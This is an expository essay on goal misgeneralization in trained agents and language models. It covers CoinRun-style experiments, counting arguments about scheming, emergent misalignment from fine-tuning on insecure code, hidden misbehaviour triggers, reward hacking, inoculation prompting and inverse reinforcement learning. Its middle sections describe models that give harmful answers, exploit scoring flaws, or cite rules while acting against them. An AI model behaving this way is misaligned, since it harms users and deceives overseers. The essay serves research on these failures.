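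### Colors, shapes and keys

Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in other games. In one, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze, and in training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse went to the corner anyway. They also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within larger and larger regions around the corner. The agents found the cheese more often as the region grew, but kept using its usual location as a guide until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, since going to the corner no longer guaranteed a reward.

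In another maze, the agent trained on a yellow diagonal line whose position varied. The test maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, leaving out those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. The agent seemed to have learned to pursue a color rather than a shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to investigate this. They noticed that shrinking the image to the agent's input size made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They therefore built simpler mazes without this problem, and at first most agents trained on a yellow line still preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

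Then they replaced the red line with a green one, and many agents preferred the green line to the yellow gem. A goal of pursuing yellow can't explain this. A goal of pursuing lines doesn't explain it well either, because an agent with that goal should have preferred the red line too.

The way the agents receive color explains this result. Each image arrives as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using only the green grid. That agent can easily see a yellow gem on a black background but can't see a red line. The grid an agent relied on was arbitrary, and could change when the researchers changed only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels.

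Further testing thus replaced both "color" and "shape" with a more precise description that nobody had initially considered. That description didn't explain everything, since whether an agent preferred green lines to red ones accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how it chose between the yellow gem and the red line. One agent preferred green lines to red lines and red lines to yellow gems, so it may have learned something about shape. The preference for color isn't general either, since Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced the agents in their mazes more than color did.

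In the last game Langosco and colleagues describe, the agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent could do well by collecting every key it saw. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward.

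Langosco and colleagues describe the goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. This description is loose because of the word "sometimes", and collecting all the keys before finishing off the chests might fit as well. The agent could also have a goal somewhere between the obvious candidates. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe such a case in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Their agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. It was trained only on short games, where monsters were nearly always around, and in longer games it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Its behavior fell between always preferring shields and preferring them only when there were monsters.

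The keys also provide a rare test of whether an agent is pursuing an object or its image, a distinction that sounds purely philosophical. The top right corner of the screen shows pictures of the keys the agent already holds, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the game trying to reach them instead of opening the remaining chests. This makes sense if the agent was pursuing anything that looks like a key, but not if it was pursuing keys that open chests. The difference can therefore show up in behavior when the game happens to include both the object and its image.

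### The goal as a probability

Langosco and colleagues also formally define goal misgeneralization. Their definition relies on a distinction that Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) draw in *Agents and Devices* between two ways to describe a system. We can describe it as a device, by giving a rule that maps its inputs to outputs, or as an agent, by saying what it is optimizing. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "if it's too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

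To compare the descriptions, an observer works out how probable the system's path τ is under each. The first sum below runs over every candidate goal R, and the second over every candidate rule d:

P(τ | agent) = sum of P(τ | R) × P(R)

P(τ | device) = sum of P(τ | d) × P(d)

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it gets low reward in the new situations and its paths there are, on average, more probable under the agent description. The behavioral objective is then a posterior distribution rather than a single goal. It gives the probability an observer assigns to each candidate goal after seeing the behavior.

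Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer initially thinks the coin, moving right and being at the wall are equally likely goals. An agent with any of these goals has a 95 percent chance of running to the end of a training level. Each level the observer watches multiplies all three probabilities by the same factor. The factors cancel out, so after 1,000 levels each goal still has a probability of one third.

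Next, the observer watches one level with the coin moved, and the agent runs past it. An agent that wanted the coin would do this 5 percent of the time, by mistake. An agent with either of the other goals would do it 80 percent of the time, and hit the coin by accident otherwise. The probability of "move right" is now:

0.80 / (0.05 + 0.80 + 0.80) ≈ 0.485

Finally, the agent reaches a permeable wall, with the coin on the near side, and walks through. Suppose an agent that wants to move right would do this with 95 percent probability, and each of the others with 5 percent.

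| Invented example | Coin | Move right | Be at the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| After 1,000 training levels | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| After one level with the coin moved | 3.0% | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| After one permeable wall | 0.3% | 94.7% | 5.0% |

One informative level changes the probabilities more than 1,000 uninformative ones. The starting probabilities matter too. An observer who began 90 percent sure of the coin, with 5 percent for each rival, would still give the coin 36 percent after the agent ran past it once, but only about 3 percent after a second such level. If two goals give the same probability to every path the agent could ever take, however, their relative odds stay where the observer first set them. The formula can't determine whether there is then a hidden fact about which of the two goals the agent has, or no such fact.

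Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on paths through a 20 by 20 grid, which they scripted rather than took from trained networks. One path led to the goal's former location and ignored its current one, and the method gave it a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. The probability was about 0.07 for a path that imitated a system that had memorized one route and wandered at random elsewhere. The researchers didn't compute these probabilities for CoinRun, because the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and it is hard to choose sensible starting probabilities for goals. The case for "move right" in CoinRun therefore rests on comparing what the agent did with what an agent pursuing each goal would do.

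The definition has other gaps. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that it never specifies what counts as low reward. This matters in CoinRun, where the agent in the replication by Armstrong and colleagues ignored the coin and still got it in more than half the levels. The observer also has to decide how an agent with a given goal would behave. Langosco and colleagues suggest training an agent on that goal and watching it, but the agent that ran past the coin had itself been trained to get the coin on the original levels. The levels used for this would have to vary enough to avoid the same failure.

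### What more levels could settle

Tests have settled some of the disputes about where the agent would go, and somebody could build tests to settle the rest. Nobody has reported levels that would distinguish a goal of moving right from a goal of touching the wall once, or that would measure a weak attraction to coins at different distances. Until someone does, these goals are underdetermined, but there is no reason to think they are indeterminate.

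Whether the agent has a goal at all is less clear. "Move right" is a goal, but it is also very close to the rule "go right, and jump if something is in the way." The agent is in much the same position as the thermostat. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer in such cases depends on the observer's prior knowledge and on how efficiently the observer can use each description. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) go further and question whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents in this way even in principle, because people can generally interpret the same system as an agent in many ways. If the rule and the goal predict the same move in every level, building more levels will not help to choose between them.

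## How training picks among goals that fit the data

When several goals fit the training data equally well, training still produces one network, which will do one particular thing when someone moves the coin. The data alone don't determine what it does, so that must also depend on other parts of the training process, such as the network's design, the algorithm that adjusts the weights and when the developers stop training. Inductive bias is whatever in this process favors some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

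### A bias in two weights

A made-up network with only two weights, a and b, shows how this works. The network looks at a scene and predicts the reward:

predicted reward = a × coin + b × wall

Here "coin" is 1 if a coin is in view and 0 if not, and the same goes for "wall". In training, the coin and the wall always appear together and the reward is always 1, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly.

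The standard training algorithm, gradient descent, changes each weight in proportion to its input. The two inputs are always equal, so both weights change by the same amount. If they start at zero, they both end at 0.5. If a starts at 0.6 and b at zero, they end at 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose the wall is larger than the coin and produces an input of 2. If both weights start at zero, b grows twice as fast as a, and training stops at a = 0.2 and b = 0.4. The wall then contributes 0.8 of the predicted reward and the coin 0.2, although the data contain no evidence that the wall matters more.

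These three networks predict rewards of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 for a coin with no wall. Anyone who has the weights can calculate these predictions. There is a fact about what each network predicts, even though the data did not determine it.

Real networks have far more weights, but Shah and colleagues describe them in much the same way. Two settings of the weights can do equally well in training and behave differently afterwards, and inductive bias and chance determine which one training finds. The bias sometimes favors what the designers want. In one version of CoinRun, Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, and the agent learned to collect it wherever it was, even though a policy of collecting coins only near the right-hand end would have done just as well in training.

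### Same score, different network

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed that chance alone can make a practical difference. They call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different networks that do equally well on new data from the training distribution.

Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same photographs, changing only the random seed. The copies got 75.9 percent of ordinary test images right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary images was a weak predictor of its score on pixelated ones. Any two copies disagreed on about 25 percent of ordinary photographs of certain objects, and on about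 51 percent of photographs of the same kinds of object in unusual settings.

The researchers found similar problems in medical systems. Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease performed similarly on images from the camera types used in training, but their performance varied more on images from a new type. Ten copies of a network that identifies skin conditions differed in how evenly they performed across skin types, although much of that variation could have been due to small samples. A hospital that chose among the copies by their ordinary test scores would get one that performed well on a new camera, or evenly across skin types, only by chance.

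D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the training data reward the wrong thing. One skin cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks did help it predict the diagnosis, so retraining with a new seed would probably produce the same fault. An underspecified process could return a better network with an equally good test score, but nothing in the process would identify it as better. We don't need to suppose that any fact is missing in either case. The researchers found how the copies differed by testing them on more images.

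### Can we count the goals?

We might try to estimate the risk that training picks a bad goal by counting the possible goals of each kind. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, applied this kind of argument to scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training so that it can pursue its own goals later. A non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to get high reward, but a schemer could have almost any goal, because behaving well in training would help it achieve that goal later. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith put more trust in the looser claim that there are enough ways to end up with a schemer that we should take the possibility seriously.

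*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) responds with a parody about a network trained to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign an answer to every pair, or about 10^430,100,828. After training on 992 problems, about 10^430,096,561 of these functions still fit the data, and almost all of them give arbitrary answers to all the other problems. The counting argument therefore implies that the network will do the same, but such networks learn to add.

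Belrose and Pope argue that networks can represent the nonsense functions, citing "poisoned" networks that researchers deliberately trained to do well on the training data and badly on everything else. These networks got nearly every training example right but less than 53 percent of the test examples, where guessing would get 50 percent. Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5 percent. The poisoned networks' weights were often quite close to those that ordinary training found, so training avoided bad solutions that were nearby.

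Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should assign equal probability to possibilities when we have no reason to favor any of them. They reject the looser argument for the same reason, and estimate the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

The parody refutes a simple count of functions, but it is less reassuring about goals, because the test problems were sums of the same kind as the training problems. The CoinRun agents also generalized well in that sense, since they could finish levels they had never seen, but they still ignored the coin when it was moved.

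Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, replied that we should count the algorithms that could produce the behavior, not the functions, which gives more weight to simple algorithms. Suppose we pick a program by flipping a coin for each of its n bits. If the program needs only k bits to do its job, the other n − k bits can be anything, so 2^(n−k) bit strings produce it. A program that needs 10 bits is therefore 1,024 times as likely as one that needs 20. This way of counting predicts that networks will generalize, and Hubinger thinks it still supports worrying about deception. He would also accept counting settings of a real network's weights, but thinks nobody understands them well enough yet.

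Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, agreed that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing, but argued that simplicity doesn't favor good goals. A program that leaves its goal blank and takes whatever is in memory is simpler than one that specifies helpfulness, just as "The goal is" is shorter than "The goal is helpfulness". If the system is clever enough to scheme, any goal it picks up this way will fit the training data, because the system will give the right answers to serve that goal. Byrnes accepted that this doesn't apply to CoinRun agents, which can't scheme, and that counting is negligible evidence of danger if scheming is ruled out for other reasons.

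Other commenters doubted that counting still added anything to the argument in these versions. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Nearly every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. Defenders of the essay added that whether more settings of the weights produce schemers than honest systems is an empirical question, and that nobody had shown that they do.

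Part of that question can be measured. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* argued in 2018 that settings of a network's weights produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate how far a trained network's weights can change before its behavior changes noticeably, which gives the volume of the region of similar networks around it. For one small language model, the chance of landing in that region at random was about one in 10^360,000,000. Networks that fit their training data but generalized badly occupied smaller regions than those that generalized well. This difference supports the "volume hypothesis", that training mostly finds good solutions because they take up more room.

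Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found the same for poisoned networks on two standard sets of images. But they also found that when there was little training data, the solutions that generalized best took up very little room, and training never found them. Adding data shrank the regions around the worse solutions faster, until the better ones were relatively large. Volume therefore favors whichever solutions take up the most room given the data, whether or not designers want them, which may be why moving the coin in 2 percent of training levels could have such a large effect.

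A May 2026 reassessment of counting arguments compared them to Bertrand's paradox, in which a probability depends on what "random" means. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside is 1/3 if you pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you pick a point along a random radius and draw the chord through it at right angles, and 1/4 if you pick the chord's midpoint anywhere in the circle. On this view, a count of goals is some evidence, but the evidence is weaker the less the way of counting resembles how developers actually train systems. A critic replied that friendly goals would be a tiny share under almost any way of counting. The response was that, of all the DNA sequences that could build something as clever as a mouse, very few would give it legs, but evolution produced legs anyway.

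Indeterminacy would cause a different problem for anyone who counts goals. If no fact distinguishes pursuing coins from pursuing coin-like patches of pixels, it is unclear whether these are one goal or two, and splitting goals more finely can make the unwanted ones look more numerous. Counting policies avoids this problem because two policies differ only if they act differently on some input. The main dispute is about how probable each policy is before training, and that question would matter just as much if every goal had definite content.

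### Following the wrong leader

Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had to visit colored spheres in the right order. The agent got a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one, and it could observe both. During training, another player often accompanied it and always visited the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow the other player and remember the route.

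After training, the researchers replaced the other player with one that visited the spheres in a bad order. The agent followed it anyway, collected repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. It could have used the penalties to work out that the player it was following was wrong, but that had never happened in training. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. They count only the first failure as goal misgeneralization, because the agent was still competently following the other player.

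Shah and colleagues define a goal as consistent with an agent's behavior if one can view the behavior as achieving it, so several goals can be consistent at once. The agent doesn't have to represent a goal or want anything. A misleading leader was enough to distinguish "follow the other player" from "visit the spheres in the right order". Training with a wider range of leaders might remove the problem, but developers would have to anticipate which kinds to include.

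Something similar happened without any change to a network's weights. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had two unknowns, and the computer asked for their values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" The examples fit both "ask about each unknown" and "ask at least one question first", and Gopher's response to 6 + 2 showed that it was following the second rule.

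Armstrong and colleagues tried to keep the rival goals as candidates instead of relying on the bias to favor the right one. Their proprietary method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), recovered the coin as a candidate goal in CoinRun. The agent explored 50 levels with the coin moved and recorded what it saw in the first 50 time steps. ACE then compared these recordings with the levels where the agent had received rewards. After a person chose the coin as the goal, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on its own estimate of the reward.

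The agent would now turn back for a coin it had passed, and it jumped straight to a coin next to monsters that the original agent had avoided. It still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. ACE used no new rewards, but it needed levels where the candidates differed and a person to choose between the candidates. Both remedies supply missing evidence, and they would be harder to apply to a system whose designers can't predict what kinds of new situation it will face.

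### Language models that learn more than the lesson

Much of the recent evidence comes from fine-tuning, in which developers train an already trained language model further on a narrower set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and not tell users about them. The model then gave bad answers on unrelated subjects, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

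The examples contained only code, so they fit at least two policies, writing insecure code and behaving badly in general. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how often models learn the second. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, then asked it to complete sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". One model wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but wrote about confronting the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

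They replicated the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it consistently, both with more than 200 billion weights. Three others showed it with one random seed but not another, much like the image classifiers. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a drop in alignment in all four models it covers, including two large open ones.

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models during fine-tuning. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, an earlier copy had learned at least 90 percent of the coding skill and showed no detectable misalignment. So a model can write insecure code without behaving badly elsewhere, and the point at which developers stop training helps determine which policy they get.

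Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that the general solution is measurably more stable and efficient than the narrow one, which may explain why training finds the broader policy. Experts in an earlier survey had failed to predict emergent misalignment. According to a summary of the same work, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, the team had to penalize changes to the model's behavior on other subjects to get models that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally.

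Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model. None fit the training data as well or better while leaving the model better behaved. This complicates the assumption that the two policies fit equally well, because the broad policy may fit slightly better. If so, training on the data pushes the model slightly toward the policy the developers don't want. Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted how it would score on particular questions afterwards. We would expect this if the inductive bias comes largely from what the model learned earlier, and it gives researchers something to measure.

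### One added sentence

Changing the context of the training examples can also change what the model learns from them. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it began to answer other questions in capitalized Spanish. When they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it for the test, the model answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned Spanish but not capitals.

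The same trick greatly reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues told the model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant". When they removed that instruction after training, the model still wrote insecure code but was much less likely to misbehave elsewhere. The instruction also worked on examples in which the assistant merely expressed odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on these examples had caused some emergent misalignment even though there is nothing evil about them.

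Tan and colleagues suggest that the model "perceives" malign intent in the examples, and that the instruction explains it away. This sounds like a claim about the content of the model's thoughts, but they also give an explanation that doesn't depend on such content. The instruction makes the model assign the answers a higher probability, so training is less likely to change its behavior everywhere. To test this, they trained a small model to associate "Alice" with answers in capitals and "Bob" with answers in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after this training.

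Teaching a model that bad behavior is acceptable is apparently not enough to prevent broader misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Models that learned to reward hack became more misaligned in general, unless they trained with inoculation prompts. The researchers also trained a model on invented documents to make it believe that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The model stated this belief even under adversarial questioning, but the belief did not protect it from becoming misaligned the way the prompts did.

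Inoculation has a drawback too. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that prompts resembling the training instruction could bring the misbehavior back, even if they had the opposite meaning. They also found hidden triggers after other remedies. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish recipes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the user was bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned.

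The effect was larger with code. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. When they asked it to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 25 percent. Further fine-tuning on 10,000 good conversations didn't reliably remove such triggers.

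One could describe the recipe model as a good assistant with a dangerous quirk about fish, or as a bad assistant that behaves well on other topics. There may be no fact about which description is right. But both predict the same answers to the same prompts, and a developer urgently needs a list of the prompts that trigger the dangerous answers. The standard questions failed to provide one because they were a poor sample of what users might ask.

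### Charter or coin

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest language-model counterpart to CoinRun. Its models had to choose one of five ships for a trading run. A model could choose the ship with the cheapest crew (the Coin motivation) or follow a set of fairness rules (the Charter). Each model first trained on a large collection of documents about dispatchers who followed one motivation or the other. It was then fine-tuned on 8,192 examples in which both motivations led to the same choice.

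When tested on cases where the motivations conflicted, the Charter model followed the Charter 90 percent of the time, and the Coin model chose the most profitable option 92 percent of the time. The fine-tuning examples were ambiguous, but the documents each model had been trained on beforehand strongly biased it toward one motivation.

The bias was also fragile. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favored the opposite motivation, the Charter model followed the Charter only 13 percent of the time, and the Coin model's rate fell to 46 percent. The documents also didn't fully make up for rules that the examples left out. Documents about two such rules raised the rate at which one model followed them from 19 to 53 percent.

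In conversation, the Charter model trained with the 2 percent of Coin examples was hard to tell from the one trained without them. Both models' answers got the rules right and expressed a preference for following rules over making a profit. Another Charter model, trained with reinforcement learning, sometimes quoted the Charter in its reasoning but still made the Coin choice.

Kripke's problem of error makes it hard to say whether such a model has the goal of following the Charter and keeps failing, or has the goal of profit and misdescribes itself. Baines and colleagues learned more by varying how much extra the Charter crew cost. The Charter model trained on only ambiguous examples chose that crew about as often whatever the extra cost. After training on the 2 percent of Coin examples, the model chose it less often as the extra cost rose. Neither random lapses from the Charter nor a goal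 of profit alone would produce this pattern. The model seems to trade off following the Charter against profit, at a rate that further tests could measure.

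## What stays open when all behavior is known

Baines and colleagues learned more about their model's goal by changing the prices it faced. Inverse reinforcement learning, a field that infers from an agent's behavior what reward it is pursuing, has a mathematical theory of such tests. Its theorems show which questions about a goal more tests can answer and which would stay open even if we had seen everything the agent could do.

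### One maze is not enough

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the usual problem of finding a policy that earns a given reward. It starts with a policy and looks for a reward that would make that policy the best one, and many rewards always fit. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two reasons for this.

Amin and Singh illustrate the first with an agent in a maze. Wherever it starts, it takes a shortest path to square x and stays there. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is also rewarding, but less so, and the agent passes through it when that adds no steps. Both explanations predict the same moves in this maze, so the experimenter moves the walls. A second maze shows that y is rewarding. A third shows that the agent prefers y if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. They call this experimental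 unidentifiability, because better experiments can remove it. The CoinRun levels with a permeable wall were an experiment of this kind.

The second reason is that the same incentives can be written in different numbers. An agent that gets rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states behaves exactly like one that gets 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. In general, nothing changes if we multiply every reward by a positive number α and add a constant c:

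R′(s) = α × R(s) + c

Multiplying only changes the units, like switching from dollars to cents. Adding a constant gives the agent the same bonus whatever it does, as long as the bonus continues after the game is over. No experiment can distinguish R from R′. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability, and it is harmless because the same behavior is optimal under both rewards in every environment.

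They prove that if the experimenter can build any environment, only this harmless kind remains. The proof is a recipe. First, give the agent direct choices between pairs of states and keep the winners, as in a knockout tournament, until only the best state is left. Find the worst state the same way, and call their rewards 1 and 0. Then, for each other state s, let the agent choose between staying in s and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The agent is indifferent when:

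R(s) = α × 0 + (1 − α) × 1 = 1 − α

If the agent's choice flips at α = 0.3, the reward of s is 0.7. The experimenter finds the α at which the choice flips by repeatedly halving the range, and can test all the states at once in one environment. For 1,024 states, it takes 10 experiments to find the best state, 10 to find the worst, and 10 more to determine every other reward to within about a thousandth.

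Both kinds of ambiguity fit on the ladder of facts. Experimental unidentifiability is ordinary underdetermination, which observing a wider range of behavior would resolve. Representational unidentifiability remains even when all behavior is known, but the reason it remains is no cause for concern.

### Assumptions behind the theorem

The result assumes a finite number of states and actions, the same states in every environment, and a reward that depends only on the state. If the agent cares about something that isn't on the list of states, the recipe can't recover it.

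It also assumes that the agent behaves optimally wherever the experimenter puts it. The agent must therefore know how each new environment works and plan perfectly for it. A CoinRun agent with fixed weights doesn't do this. It acts on habits it learned in its training levels, and its behavior in an unusual level may not be optimal for any simple goal.

The experimenter also has to know where the agent ends and the environment begins. If someone puts a colored filter over a robot's camera, we could say that they changed the robot or its surroundings. The theorem compares one agent across many environments, so it applies only once we have decided what counts as part of the agent.

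A constant reward function also fits the results of every experiment, because if all states have the same reward, every policy is optimal, including the one we observed. Amin and Singh set this case aside by not requiring their method to succeed when the agent's reward is constant. That is reasonable for a mouse in a maze, but with a trained network, we are sometimes trying to find out whether it is pursuing anything at all.

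Amin and Singh themselves call unlimited control of the environment unrealistic. They simulated an experimenter who could only place walls in a maze of 10 by 10 squares. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 point, and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best method that used a single maze misjudged some square by more than 5 points on average. They prove that an experimenter with a limited choice of environments can do nearly as well as the best possible plan by choosing, each time, the environment guaranteed to rule out the most candidate rewards.

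### An agent that always goes right

The assumption of optimal behavior does much of the work. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show what happens without it. They describe an agent as a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy π:

p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the whole policy and how the environment works, which puts the observer on the middle rung. They point out that *any* reward still fits, because for every reward, some planner turns it into the observed policy. The planner includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann were thinking of human agents, but the mathematics applies to any policy.

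A small game shows what this means. An agent starts on the first square of a corridor with 10 squares and has two buttons, left and right. The game ends when it reaches the tenth square or has made 1,000 moves. The agent always presses right, so it finishes in nine moves. At least three descriptions fit:

- It gets 1 point for pressing right and 0 for pressing left, and picks the button that earns more on the next move.
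- It gets −1 point for pressing right and 0 for pressing left, and picks the button that earns less on the next move.
- It has no reward and follows the rule "press right".

The second description reverses the sign of the first one's reward, and its planner picks the worst option instead of the best, so the two reversals cancel. All three descriptions predict the same move in every corridor anyone could build. Amin and Singh's recipe can't distinguish them because it assumes a planner that maximizes.

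Now suppose a developer gives the reward from each description to a new system that plans the whole game in advance and maximizes its total points.

| Description of the old agent | Points for right | Points for left | Old agent | New system with the same reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes "right" | 1 | 0 | Always presses right | Presses right 504 times by going back and forth |
| Minimizes the opposite reward | −1 | 0 | Always presses right | Never presses right |
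| Follows a fixed rule | 0 | 0 | Always presses right | Could do anything |

The first reward seems the natural one, but a new system given this reward doesn't copy the old agent. Finishing the game after nine moves would earn only 9 points, so the new system goes to the ninth square and steps left and right until time runs out. The old agent never did this because it looked only one move ahead. That limitation was in its planner, which the developer didn't reuse.

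The first two descriptions may be the same account of the machine in different notation. Engineers can write the same program as one that maximizes a reward or one that minimizes a cost. This causes problems when someone passes on the numbers without saying whether high or low is good.

### Why simplicity does not settle the split

We might hope to rule out the strange descriptions by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has two steps:

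K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a little

K(strange pair) ≤ K(π) + a little

The first line holds because applying the planner to the reward gives the policy. The second holds because a short instruction turns any policy into a strange pair, such as "reward whatever the policy does" or "ignore the reward and follow the policy". Together, the lines imply that the strange pairs are never much more complex than the sensible one. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a few extra symbols. A sensible account of what a person wants is therefore about as simple as one on which the person wants the opposite and is terrible at getting it.

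The size of "a little" depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the sensible pair could have the shortest program, so the result holds only for languages in which these basic operations are short.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible pair is considerably *more* complex than the strange ones. A sensible account of a person has to include which choices are mistakes and how large they are, and the strange pairs contain no such information. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a sensible account has to get that difference right too.

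This part of the argument is weaker. The shortest program for a person's behavior might work by representing what the person wants and how they go wrong. The sensible pair would then be about as short as the strange ones, which have to contain the same policy. In physics, we could similarly replace the laws of nature with a single law that lists everything that happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless to physicists. But this objection can at best show that the sensible pair is a few symbols shorter than the strange ones, and it doesn't rule out the pair with reversed signs.

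People also comment on their own mistakes, for example by saying that they should be exercising instead of watching television. Such remarks help only if we assume they are sincere and well informed. The remarks are also behavior, and a strange enough planner can account for them.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational planning. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share such assumptions. Without any, whatever policy an AI system chooses on a person's behalf, some reward that fits the person's behavior makes the policy's loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

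There may still be a fact about how to split a network into planner and reward, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only behavior, while a developer also has the network's internals. Their result does show that knowing all of the behavior doesn't settle the split, so the question is above the middle rung.

### Handing a goal to another system

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay by one of the two authors, compares this problem with a joke theory in physics, in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No data could favor either theory over the other, but the choice makes no practical difference because all we want from them is predictions.

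Two accounts of a person's preferences can be just as impossible to tell apart, but we might want to use them for more than prediction. If someone programs an AI system to satisfy the preferences, the accounts could have "vastly different consequences". A reader's comment on the essay gives the example of a person who drinks a lot of coffee. The person may want the coffee, or may prefer to drink less but be unable to wake up without it. An AI system could also conclude that everyone wants heroin, because people who try it go on to want it, and that those who abstain are making a mistake. Paired with a suitable theory of human error, this account fits people's behavior as well as a sensible one does, but an AI system that acted on it would hand out heroin.

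The ambiguity about the always-right agent's goal can't change that agent's own moves, even in a new corridor, but it matters when someone extracts a goal from one system and gives it to another planner. Developers do this when they infer what users want and train an assistant to provide it. They would also do it if they described an existing model's goal and used the description as the reward for a more capable successor.

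### Which differences survive a change of environment

Even if we knew the planner, we might not be able to use an inferred reward in other environments. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed that what stays ambiguous about the reward, even with unlimited data from one environment, depends on the kind of data. A perfect agent's behavior shows only which actions are best. If an agent instead makes large mistakes less often than small ones, the frequency of each mistake also shows how much worse that option is.

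For most kinds of data, the remaining ambiguity is harmless if we only want the best policy for the same environment. Two kinds of ambiguity matter when the environment changes.

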